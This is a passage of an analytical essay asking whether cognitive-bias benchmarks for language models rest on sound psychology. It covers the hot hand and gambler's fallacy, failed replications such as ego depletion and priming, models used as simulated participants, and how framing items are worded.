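Fans could also be right that the hot hand exists and wrong about how much it matters. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand where there is none, or respond too strongly to a real one. Gilovich and his co-authors had asked the Cornell players to bet on upcoming shots and concluded that the players could not predict the results. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled those bets, they found that shooters did about 7 percentage points better on shots that bettors had expected to go in. In another experiment,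 semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each one improved after three hits, without having seen the shots. Their rankings had a 0.60 correlation with the real improvements. These results show that people can detect something, but not that their estimates are accurate, since someone who expects a 40-point jump after three hits is still mistaken if the real one is 5.

### An outdated claim in CogBias

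The 1985 conclusion still appears in research on language models. Huang and colleagues (2026) write in an appendix on "randomness misperception" that Gilovich and his co-authors "famously demonstrated" the hot hand fallacy and that perceived streaks in shooting are consistent with random variation. They do not cite Miller and Sanjurjo's paper. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the hot hand fallacy as "Belief that past successes predict future success". Taken literally, that belief is often true, since past success is evidence of ability.

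The outdated description of the hot hand in CogBias's appendix could distort the models' scores only if some test items depended on it, and none appear to. Huang and colleagues place randomness misperception in their Information Processing family, but all the data for that family come from CoBBLEr. CoBBLEr has seven subtypes, including order bias, distraction and a preference for following the majority, none of which concerns streaks. The Judgment family uses Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases, which do not include the gambler's fallacy either. CogBias therefore has no streak items that would need to state whether the outcomes are independent.

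The same appendix cites Hagendorff and colleagues' 2023 paper for the finding that GPT models showed a gambler's fallacy when predicting sequences. That citation also appears to be wrong. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski used cognitive reflection problems, such as the one about lily pads, and semantic illusions, which are questions built on a false assumption that readers tend to miss. Neither task involves predicting the next outcome in a random sequence.

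### Coins and basketball players

A benchmark that does ask about streaks may have a problem, depending on how the question describes the process. The answer to Bini and colleagues' question about an unbiased coin is still one half. Miller and Sanjurjo's proof assumes independent trials with a constant chance of success, so it cannot show that the next toss of such a coin depends on earlier ones.

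Their result does change the answer to a different question about the same coin. Suppose an item says that someone will flip a fair coin 100 times and record each flip that follows five heads in a row, then asks what share of the recorded flips we should expect to be heads. The correct answer is about 35 per cent. If the designer wrote "50 per cent" in the answer key, a model that answered correctly would lose marks.

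Miller and Sanjurjo describe a lottery ticket that would mislead many people in the same way. The seller flips a fair coin four times and records each flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there are no flips to record, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth $4, although it looks as if it should be worth $5, because it pays out on only four of the ten equally likely sequences that settle the bet.

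Suppose a basketball player makes half her shots and has just made three in a row. A designer who relied on the 1985 paper would mark "50 per cent" as correct for the next shot and treat anything higher as the hot hand fallacy. That answer key no longer has good evidence behind it. If we split the corrected Cornell difference evenly around her average, her chance would be 56 or 57 per cent, but that estimate comes from college players shooting without a defender. In a game, closer defence or a harder shot might lower her chance. The question doesn't give enough information to determine the right number, so a model that answers 55 per cent has made no demonstrable error.

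The designer could fix the item by adding that every shot has a 50 per cent chance of going in, regardless of earlier shots. The item would then have a definite answer, but it would test the same reasoning as a question about coin flips. To test whether a model understands real streaks, the designer would have to compare its forecasts with shooting records.

### Expecting a reversal when the process is unknown

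The gambler's fallacy also has a defence based on uncertainty about the process. Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, imagines office workers who bet on whether a Prius or a Jeep will get the best parking space each day. They know that each car wins half the time in the long run, but they don't know why. The process is "steady" if each day's result is independent of the others. It is "switchy" if a driver who loses sets off earlier the next morning, which tends to end streaks. It is "sticky" if drivers who lose get discouraged and stop trying, which tends to prolong streaks.

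A worker who is unsure should weight the forecast from each process by how likely she thinks that process is. In one of Dorst's examples, a car has won three days in a row. The chance that it wins again is 26 per cent if the process is switchy, 50 per cent if it is steady and 74 per cent if it is sticky. A worker who gives those possibilities probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent should calculate

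0.4 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.74 ≈ 0.45

and expect the streak to end. She has reasoned correctly, even if the process is in fact steady.

Dorst argues that people would consider a switchy process more likely than a sticky one because independent outcomes resemble switchy outcomes more closely. A switchy process tends to break streaks early, which brings the chances back towards 50–50, whereas a sticky process tends to produce long streaks, during which the chances stay far from 50–50. People who watch independent outcomes therefore get evidence against the sticky process faster than evidence against the switchy one.

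In Dorst's simulations, reasoners who follow Bayes' rule and start with equal confidence in all three processes lean, on average, towards the switchy one as they learn. If they remember every outcome, this lean soon has almost no effect. After 150 outcomes, they are about 95 per cent confident that the process is steady and give a three-day streak about a 49 per cent chance of continuing. Reasoners who remember only a summary of the outcomes can keep a larger lean, however many they observe.

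This argument is a good defence of someone watching an unfamiliar process, but a weak defence of a wrong answer to a question that states how the process works. Dorst agrees that anyone who knows the tosses are independent knows that a switch is no more likely than a continuation. In his view, people who expect a switch either lack that knowledge or fail to use it. He adds that even with real coins, the result depends slightly on the starting position. A coin tossed and caught by hand lands on the side that started face up about 51 per cent of the time.

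A benchmark can avoid the problem by saying both that the coin is fair and that the tosses are independent. The word "unbiased" in Bini and colleagues' item strictly specifies only the long-run share of heads, and a process that alternates more often than independent tosses would can also produce heads half the time. Most readers will assume independence too, so the item's answer key holds in practice.

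Telling the model that the odds are fixed matters more in tests with slot machines than in tests with coins because, as Dorst points out, real slot machines can change their payout probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machine games and searched their responses for language associated with gambling. Some models interpreted recent outcomes as a hot or cold streak, which the paper classed as reading structure into independent events. That is an error if the model knew that the odds were the same on every spin. Otherwise, the model had some reason to learn from the results. The keyword list is also imprecise, because it includes "streak" and "trend", which a model could use to explain why a streak does not matter.

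Uncertainty about the process may not explain all of the human behaviour either. In *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, Bradley (2024) truthfully told 201 online participants that they would see independent tosses of a fair coin. They saw 14 tosses at a time and made predictions about the fifteenth. They tended to bet on a reversal when choosing heads or tails, but the same people leaned towards the hot hand when estimating how often the next toss would be heads. Only 18 participants gave the best possible answer to every question.

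Dorst's theory predicts more gambler's reasoning in bets than in estimates, since even a slight lean toward one outcome is enough to decide a bet. It does not obviously predict that the lean will change direction. Bradley suggests that participants giving estimates did not fully believe the coin was fair and used the earlier tosses to judge it. The correct probability was one half in both conditions, but even the direction of the typical "human-like" error depended on the format of the question.

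### Predicting a toss and generating a sequence

GPT-4 gave the right probability for the next toss but generated runs that were too short. These results are compatible because giving the probability only requires stating a number, while generating a good sequence requires producing "heads" half the time without earlier outputs influencing later ones. Even a small preference for one word will show up over many flips.

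*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) proposes reducing this bias by adapting rejection sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and accepts or rejects each by a rule so that the accepted ones follow a target distribution. In the adapted version, the language model is given a description of the rule and states in words whether to accept each candidate. This may produce better coin flips, but it would be odd to say that it corrects a gambler's fallacy, since a model can generate poor flips even when it correctly states that the probability is one half.

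Prediction tasks also differ in whether past outcomes should affect the prediction. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) prompts a model to evaluate a coin's bias from the number of heads so far and then predict the number in 100 flips. The earlier flips are evidence about the coin, as they are for the coin of unknown bias in BayesBench, so a model that always answers 50 because "coins have no memory" is wrong to ignore them.

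Generated sequences are harder to score than predictions because no single sequence is wrong. Five heads in a row is as likely as any other particular result of five tosses. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns across many flips. An obvious way is to compare what follows a run of heads with what follows a run of tails, but this is the kind of comparison that went wrong in the Cornell study.

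Suppose a researcher asks a model for many sequences of 40 coin flips, and the model's flips are perfectly random. For each sequence, she subtracts the share of heads after three tails in a row from the share after three heads in a row, then averages the differences. Miller and Sanjurjo's figures imply an average of about −20 percentage points, so she would report a strong gambler's fallacy where there is none. She can avoid this by pooling the flips from all the sequences before calculating the shares, or by comparing her result with the same analysis of simulated coin tosses in sequences of the same length.

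## Do benchmarks rest on effects that failed to replicate in people?

A statistical correction overturned the hot hand finding without a new experiment. Researchers came to doubt other well-known effects in psychology after repeating the experiments with many more people and finding little or no effect. A benchmark built on such an effect would compare models with a human tendency that may not exist.

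### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the supposed weakening of self-control after a person uses it. Roy Baumeister and others proposed in *Ego depletion* (1998) that self-control and choice draw on one limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In their first experiment, people who made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates later gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles.

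A 2010 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, put the effect at a Cohen's d of 0.62. This means depleted people did worse on average by about six tenths of a standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within each group.

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The laboratories used a computer task from a 2014 study by Sripada and others, which had reported an effect size of 0.69. Their combined effect size was 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. According to Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory*, all but one of the laboratories had predicted at least a small effect.

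Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the task was new and mostly untested. Baumeister had passed it on to the organisers only after they turned down the procedures he normally used. Sripada's team noted that their own participants were paid members of the public who had waited an hour for a dose of Ritalin or a placebo to take effect. They said these participants may have tried harder than unpaid students.

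In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, using tasks that specialists in ego depletion had proposed. In some laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half had to avoid words containing A or N. They then answered questions that call for careful estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon has. In the others, participants crossed out the letter "e" under simple or complicated rules, then tried to trace figures, two thirds of which were impossible. The combined effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30.

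The researchers had excluded 30 per cent of the participants under rules fixed in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that an editor had this result moved to a supplement. But both 0.06 and 0.08 are less than a seventh of the 2010 estimate, so the choice between them makes little practical difference.

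Baumeister also argues that most failed replications never depleted anyone. The writing task gives some evidence against this. People who had to avoid the two letters rated the task as far harder and more effortful than the others (d = 3.09), yet they did practically as well on the estimation questions afterwards (d = 0.01). But the tasks in the 36 laboratories increased reported fatigue by only 0.24 standard deviations. If depletion requires real tiredness, five minutes of writing without those letters may not be enough to cause it.

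A longer task does produce an effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 2,078 people in 14 samples spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding attention task before a test of self-control. They found effect sizes of 0.31 to 0.35. Baumeister thinks this should settle the debate. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht accepts the result but regards it as ordinary mental fatigue, and says researchers would have to retest the claims based on short tasks from scratch. His reading fits the evidence better, because half an hour of hard concentration seems to impair self-control, but the study doesn't show that a few minutes of resisting chocolate would.

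### Behavioural priming

Behavioural priming is a change in behaviour caused by a cue, such as a word or picture, whose influence the person does not notice. Kahneman gave it a chapter in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, examined the studies cited there and argued that their results were too good to be true. Many of the studies were underpowered, with too few participants to detect a real effect reliably. If each of ten studies has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, all ten will succeed only about once in a thousand attempts. An unbroken record of success therefore suggests that researchers left failures unpublished or tried different analyses until one produced a positive result.

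Kahneman replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", a mistake he and Tversky had warned about in 1974. He added, in the passage quoted by Mind Hacks' *The Social Priming Studies in “Thinking Fast and Slow”* (2017), that priming effects could not be as large or as robust as his chapter suggested.

### Why these failures barely touch the benchmarks

Knipper and colleagues test eight biases, and Malberg and colleagues test 30, which CogBias reuses. Neither set includes ego depletion or behavioural priming.

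Ego depletion would be difficult to test on a language model. Answering a question does not change the model's parameters, and a new conversation normally starts with no trace of the previous one. A designer could put a demanding task and a test of persistence into the same conversation, but if the model then did worse, the cause might be the length of the text. The same problem would affect a test of decision fatigue, the related claim that people choose less well after making many decisions.

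Priming is easier to imitate, because any words in a prompt can affect a model's reply. Anchoring tests already work in a similar way, but the evidence for anchoring comes from separate experiments and doesn't depend on whether people walk more slowly after reading words about old age.

### Judgment experiments in the Many Labs projects

In the Many Labs projects, dozens of laboratories run the same short experiments with the same materials and pool the results. Richard Klein and others published the first project in 2014. It tested 13 effects, and ten replicated consistently, including anchoring, sunk costs and a version of the gambler's fallacy. The two clear failures were both priming effects.

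Many Labs 2, from 2018, repeated 28 studies, and 15 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Fourteen of the 28 use only text that can be given to a language model, and nine of those 14 replicated. That rate is somewhat higher than in a more recent project across the social and behavioural sciences. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* reports that researchers in that project tested findings from 164 published studies and replicated about half.

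In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave the 14 text-only studies to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The table shows eight of them, with all effect sizes given as Cohen's d. A negative value means the effect ran in the opposite direction to the original claim.

| Claimed effect | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
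| People think others would choose as they do (traffic ticket) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| The same, for appearing in a television commercial | 0.79 | 1.18 | Almost no variation |
| A costly scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| Students who have not prepared think the teacher is more likely to call on them | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust that others will save water | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
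| Reading about an orderly natural world makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| A kiss from a film star gains appeal over $50 when both are unlikely | 0.74 | −0.08 | Almost no variation |
| A parent with extreme traits is chosen more often both to receive and to be denied custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |

The first five effects in the table replicated and the last three did not, but the effects differed greatly in size. The "consumers" effect counts as replicated although it was only about a seventh of its original size. Both examples of people overestimating how many others agree with them were stronger than in the original studies. The 14 studies also include a framing problem by Tversky and Kahneman about travelling to another shop for a discount, which replicated with a smaller effect.

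The judgment effects that benchmark designers most often borrow replicated comparatively well in the two projects, so there is no sign that benchmarks rest mainly on effects that vanish in larger samples. However, a designer who took a human baseline from an original paper could still get the size of the effect badly wrong.

### A thousand copies of the same answer

Park and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each study, at a temperature of 1.0, expecting the replies to vary as people's do. In six studies the replies varied so little that the researchers could not run their planned analysis. They call this the "correct answer" effect. On the trolley problem, which asks whether one may sacrifice one person to save five, nearly every run gave the same answer.

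These answers did not always reflect a stable view. When asked to place itself on a political scale, GPT-3.5 identified as conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs, but as liberal in 99.3 per cent when the answer options were in reverse order. Most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed.

Of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three and matched the Many Labs 2 result in three. These counts depend partly on sample size. In the "consumers" study, the model's effect of 0.11 was almost identical to the human effect of 0.12, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and so counted as a failure to replicate.

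Low variation also inflates the effect sizes that can still be measured. Suppose people rate one gift half a point more generous than another, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, so Cohen's d is 0.5. If a model's ratings differ by the same half point but have a standard deviation of only 0.05, d is 10, twenty times as large. Low variation may explain much of GPT-3.5's effect size of 9.25 for the scarf and the coat.

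Somewhat newer models also give less varied responses than people do. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked models to act as sellers in simulated auctions and set the lowest price they would accept. Across 60 rounds for each of 40 sellers, people's prices had a standard deviation of 23.3. The figure was 11.7 for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the researchers had given each simulated seller the profile of a real person.

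### Effects that people did not show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran a much larger comparison. An early version covered 154 experiments and one model, GPT-4. The revised version of June 2025 covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In all the experiments, which come from leading psychology and management journals, people respond to written scenarios.

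The three models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, where one change to the scenario shifts the average response. They reproduced 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 published findings about the media and found a wider gap. It reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects and 27 per cent of the interactions.

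These percentages measure agreement with published papers, not with people. Suppose that only 50 of 100 published effects are real, and a model reproduces 77 of the 100. At least 27 of the effects it reproduces are then ones that people do not have. The share of real effects among Cui and colleagues' experiments is unknown, but the further a model's rate exceeds that share, the more false findings the model must be reproducing.

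Some of the experiments had found no significant effect in people, but the models produced one in 68 to 83 per cent of those cases. Overall, the models' effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones. Ning Li, one of the researchers, suggests in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that people are distracted and inconsistent, while repeated calls to one model are essentially the same, so the models' responses vary less within each group.

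Li's explanation is plausible, so some of the extra effects could be real ones that the human studies were too noisy to detect. But it also means that statistical significance is a poor test for a model. A researcher can generate as many replies as she can pay for, and with enough of them, almost any sensitivity to wording becomes significant. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations passes the usual threshold with 1,000 replies in each condition, whereas a study with 50 people in each condition would need a difference of about 0.4.

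The exaggeration varies greatly between models. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label from an AI system. The label accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2 per cent in GPT-5.2's and 16.8 per cent in those of Llama 3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters. This is a single experiment, but GPT-5.2's result suggests that models do not always exaggerate human effects.

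### Can a model tell which studies will replicate?

If models have learned real regularities in human behaviour, they might reproduce sound findings but not unsound ones. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this idea on the same 14 studies, nine of which had replicated in people. They collected 1,000 replies for each experimental set-up from GPT-4o and three small open models. They counted a significant effect in the original direction in a model's replies as a prediction that the study was replicable.

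They report F1 scores of up to 0.77, which sounds impressive. F1 combines precision, the share of studies predicted to replicate that really did, with recall, the share of replicable studies that the model identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

But someone who knew nothing about the studies could do just as well by calling all 14 replicable. That would give a precision of 9/14 (0.64), a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.78.

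The 0.77 is Mistral 7B's score at a temperature of 1.0, and it covers only 11 studies. Saynova and colleagues dropped a study if a model refused to answer or gave too many unusable replies. Seven of the 11 were replicable, so labelling all 11 replicable would again give an F1 of 0.78.

Precision is more informative here, because it falls whenever a model reproduces an effect that people do not show. Mistral predicted that six of the 11 studies would replicate, and five of them had, which gives a precision of 0.83. Predicting that all 11 would replicate gives 0.64. But six studies picked at random would include at least five that replicated about 20 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging for such a small model but too weak to rely on.

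High precision can also come from uniform answers. When a model gave the same reply in every run, Saynova and colleagues could not calculate an effect, so they counted the study as predicted not to replicate. A model that never varied would therefore never be counted as predicting that a false finding would replicate. At a temperature of 0.1, Mistral had perfect precision but identified only two of the nine replicable studies.

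GPT-4o did worse at a temperature of 1.0. It reproduced five effects, three of which had failed to replicate in people. One of these was that reading about an orderly world makes people keener to pursue their goals. GPT-4o's effect size was only 0.10, but it was statistically significant because there were so many replies.

Changing the temperature could reverse a result. In the "tempting fate" effect, an unprepared student expects to be called on. GPT-4o showed this effect at a temperature of 0.5 and the opposite effect at 1.0, and both results were statistically significant. A benchmark that reported only one of these temperatures would have missed the reversal.

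### What a failed replication leaves to score

Suppose a benchmark used the custody problem, in which some respondents choose which of two parents should receive custody and others choose which should be denied it. One parent is average in every way, while the other has striking strengths and weaknesses. Denying one parent custody means awarding it to the other, so if respondents were consistent, the percentage awarding custody to the second parent and the percentage denying it to that parent would add up to 100. Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that they added up to more, because people looked for strengths when awarding custody and for weaknesses when denying it.

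Many Labs 2 found a slight tendency the other way, but GPT-3.5 showed Shafir's original effect very strongly, perhaps because it had picked up the published result from its training data. It would be wrong to call its answers human-like based on the 1993 paper. They were still inconsistent, because the share of answers choosing an option and the share rejecting it should add up to 100 per cent, regardless of how people respond.

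A test of ego depletion would have no such answer key. No rule of logic or probability determines how long a person should persist with an unsolvable puzzle, and giving up early may be sensible. Without a reliable human effect, there would also be no human result to compare the model with.

Even when an effect did replicate in people, a model can differ from them because it reasons better. GPT-4o, unlike GPT-3.5, rated the more expensive coat as the more generous gift. This makes it a poor substitute for human shoppers, though it could still give good advice on what a gift is worth.

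When a model is used to simulate people, the size of the human effect matters as well as its direction. A model with a "tempting fate" effect of 0.39 would match the original study, but its effect would be more than twice as large as the one in Many Labs 2. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats simulated participants as a problem of statistical estimation, recommends collecting at least some new human responses to the same experiment. This would also help with the many paradigms that nobody has repeated on the scale of Many Labs, where a designer has only the original figure or a small follow-up.

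## What does a framing effect in a model show?

A framing effect is a change in choice caused only by a change in how the options are described. The most famous example replicates well in people, so researchers argue mainly about whether the effect is a mistake. This dispute matters for benchmarks because their designers usually assume that it is.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600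 would. In the first group, 72 per cent chose the sure option, compared with 22 per cent in the second.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a reasonable person can prefer the certainty or the gamble. The alleged error is switching between them when the wording changes. This violates description invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on how the options are described.

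Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. A common version of the theory values a gain of *x* lives at *x* to the power 0.88. Saving 200 lives for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option looks better. For losses, the same formula gives about 195 for 400 certain deaths and about 186 for a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, so the gamble looks less bad. These figures leave out the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities. Loss aversion, the extra weight that people are said to give to losses, does not affect the result because it multiplies both death figures equally.

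The framing effect is well established in people. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a Cohen's d of 0.60 from the first Many Labs project and 0.52 from a 2018 meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished failures. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of 0.61 on a similar scale.

But the original gap of 50 percentage points is about twice the usual one. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies found that 63 per cent of participants chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41 per cent when it was described as a loss. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found a gap of 24 points with the standard wording, and a slight majority of his American participants chose the sure option even in the loss version. A benchmark designer who counted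 a framing effect only when the majority choice reversed would find none in that group, although the wording clearly influenced their choices.

### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". For these readers, the two descriptions of the sure option mean different things.

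Suppose a reader of the first version expects a quarter of the 400 unmentioned people to survive as well. The sure option then saves 300 people on average, while the gamble saves 200. If the same reader expects a quarter of the 200 people unmentioned in the second version to die, 450 people die under the sure option and only 150 survive. Someone who only wants to save as many people as possible should therefore choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

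Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 per cent of his participants chose the sure option in the gain version and 26 per cent in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each condition the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong effect. They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration, with combined figures of 63 and 25 per cent for two recent years. Adding "exactly" therefore does not remove the effect, though some people may still switch because they read the numbers as minimums.

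Stating what happens to everyone also closes the gap. The original problem gives both the good and the bad outcome of the gamble, but for the sure option it gives only the number who survive or only the number who die. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults every combination of complete and incomplete descriptions, in four scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table, with wording adapted to the 600-person problem, shows how often they chose the gamble when its description was complete.

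| What the sure option mentions | "Saved" version | "Die" version |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 23.8% ("200 saved") | 25.5% ("200 do not die") |
| Deaths only | 35.2% ("400 not saved") | 47.5% ("400 die") |
| Both | 25.0% | 34.9% |

The classic effect is usually measured by comparing the top left cell with the middle right cell, a gap of 23.7 points. Averaged over the first two rows and columns, about 17 of those points come from telling people about deaths instead of survivors, and about 7 come from the change of verb.

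This fits Mandel's account, but it fits a rival account equally well. According to the rival account, people like an option best when its description contains only good news, less when it contains both good and bad, and least when it contains only bad news. DeKay shows that simple versions of the two accounts predict the same choices in all his conditions.

The effect in the bottom row is harder to defend as a sensible reading of the text. When both halves are stated, "at least" is no longer a plausible reading, yet a gap of 9.9 points remained. Earlier studies had mostly found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in those conditions. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less extreme than "no people will be saved", so the bad half of the sure option weighs less in the "saved" version. This would explain the remaining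 effect but would not make it more rational.

### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie make a different objection in *Framing effects and rationality*. A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent sentences can be evidence. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full.

Suppose doctors describe a treatment by its survival rate 70 per cent of the time when it is better than the alternatives and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse. Otherwise they give its mortality rate. A patient who starts out thinking the treatment is equally likely to be better or worse should put the chance that it is better at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64 per cent, after hearing "80 per cent survive", and at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33 per cent, after hearing "20 per cent die". The patient therefore has good reason to react differently to the two descriptions. Sher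 and McKenzie conclude that descriptions must lead to the same choice only if they carry the same information, including information about the speaker.

The argument is strongest for attribute framing, where people evaluate one thing described by one proportion, such as beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how listeners may infer from "lean" that the beef is leaner than usual, a comparison they need in order to rate it. The disease problem gives numbers for both programmes, so readers have less to infer, and Sher and McKenzie say the role of such information is less clear there. It could still matter if readers took "200 people will be saved" as a recommendation.

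Defenders of description invariance can reply that once a person knows two descriptions are equivalent, changing their choice with the description is indefensible. In 2001, James Druckman described the sure option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared. This suggests that people who see both descriptions do not insist on treating the outcomes differently. But Druckman had added the missing number as well as the second verb, so the effect would also have disappeared if incomplete information had caused it.

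The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to have different preferences under two descriptions one knows to be equivalent. Agamemnon can see that sacrificing his daughter is both obeying a goddess and murdering his child, and each description gives him a different reason. Bermúdez may be right about Agamemnon, but it is difficult to find a comparable reason in "200 saved, 400 not saved" that is missing from "400 die, 200 do not die". Kühberger thinks the charge of irrationality rests on "shaky ground", but concedes that different preferences are harder to defend when the frames are plainly equivalent.

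### How benchmarks word their framing items

Benchmark papers rarely discuss any of this. Huang and colleagues write that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe identical outcomes, and they cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger to confirm that the framing effect is robust. Kühberger still thinks so, but he no longer accepts what they infer from the effect.

Malberg and colleagues mostly avoid the "at least" problem by using percentages and a rating scale, as in their item about a department's satisfied or dissatisfied clients. That item tests attribute framing, where Sher and McKenzie's objection is strongest. In addition, the two descriptions are equivalent only if no client is neutral. A department with 90 per cent satisfied clients has at most 10 per cent dissatisfied, but one with 10 per cent dissatisfied clients may have fewer than 90 per cent satisfied. A model therefore has some reason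 to rate the first department higher, and part of the average framing score of 0.41 could reflect such reasons.

*CBEval* (2024) asks models to choose between stocks described by their profit or loss percentages, and treats a low loss percentage as equivalent to a high profit percentage. The two are equivalent if the figures are shares of trades that made or lost money and no trade broke even, but not if they are rates of return.

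Knipper and colleagues' question about two surgeons is easier to defend. It has a right answer if "success" means survival, so it does not need a second version.

In an early test with the disease problem, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) varied the probability that the gamble would save everyone. When it was below one half, as in the original, GPT-3 chose the gamble 11 per cent of the time in the "save" version and 60 per cent in the "die" version. That gap of 49 points is close to the 50 points in the 1981 experiment. When the probability was above one half, the figures were 84 and 94 per cent, and the gap was only 9 points. A benchmark that used only the original probability would have shown a large effect, but not how much it shrank at higher probabilities.

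### Voting to survive

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report one of the largest framing effects in the literature. They asked 82 models to choose A or B in a vote by all living humans. In the first version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of the voters choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of replies to the first version and 68.8 per cent of replies to the second.

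The two versions, which Wang and Zhang call logically equivalent, state different facts. The first says that people who choose A survive if A wins, which is the main selfish reason to choose A. The second never says this, the same kind of omission as the missing half of the disease problem. It does mention that everyone can survive, which readers of the first version have to work out. Wang and Zhang check the equivalence with a table of outcomes in which they fill these gaps themselves. Most readers would probably fill them in the same way, but the 64.5-point difference still reflects a change in the stated facts as well as in the wording.

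Wang and Zhang's appendix compares replies with and without visible reasoning. Without reasoning, the models chose B in 5.4 per cent of replies to the first version and 81.1 per cent of replies to the second, a gap of about 76 points. With reasoning, the figures were 0.3 and 25.4 per cent, a gap of about 25 points. Models that reasoned may have worked out the unstated outcomes. They may also have differed from the other models in other ways, since Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random. They present the comparison as exploratory. An easy test of the first explanation would be to state all four outcomes in both versions.

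### When the right answer stays the same

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied framing in tests of social stereotypes, including BBQ's ambiguous stories about two people. Some questions are about a negative trait and others about a neutral or positive one, but the correct answer is always that the story does not give enough information to tell.

This result is easier to interpret than a switch in the disease problem, because naming either person is an error in both the positive and the negative question, so the two need not be equivalent. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, stereotyping was about twice as strong on average with negative questions. But in another test, which counted harmful replies to prompts about stereotypes, all eight models gave more harmful replies to the positively worded prompts. The smallest Llama model gave harmful replies to 8.8 per cent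 of the positive prompts and 3.5 per cent of the negative ones. These results do not support a general rule that negative wording makes models worse, and a benchmark with only one wording could make a model look fairer or less fair than it is.

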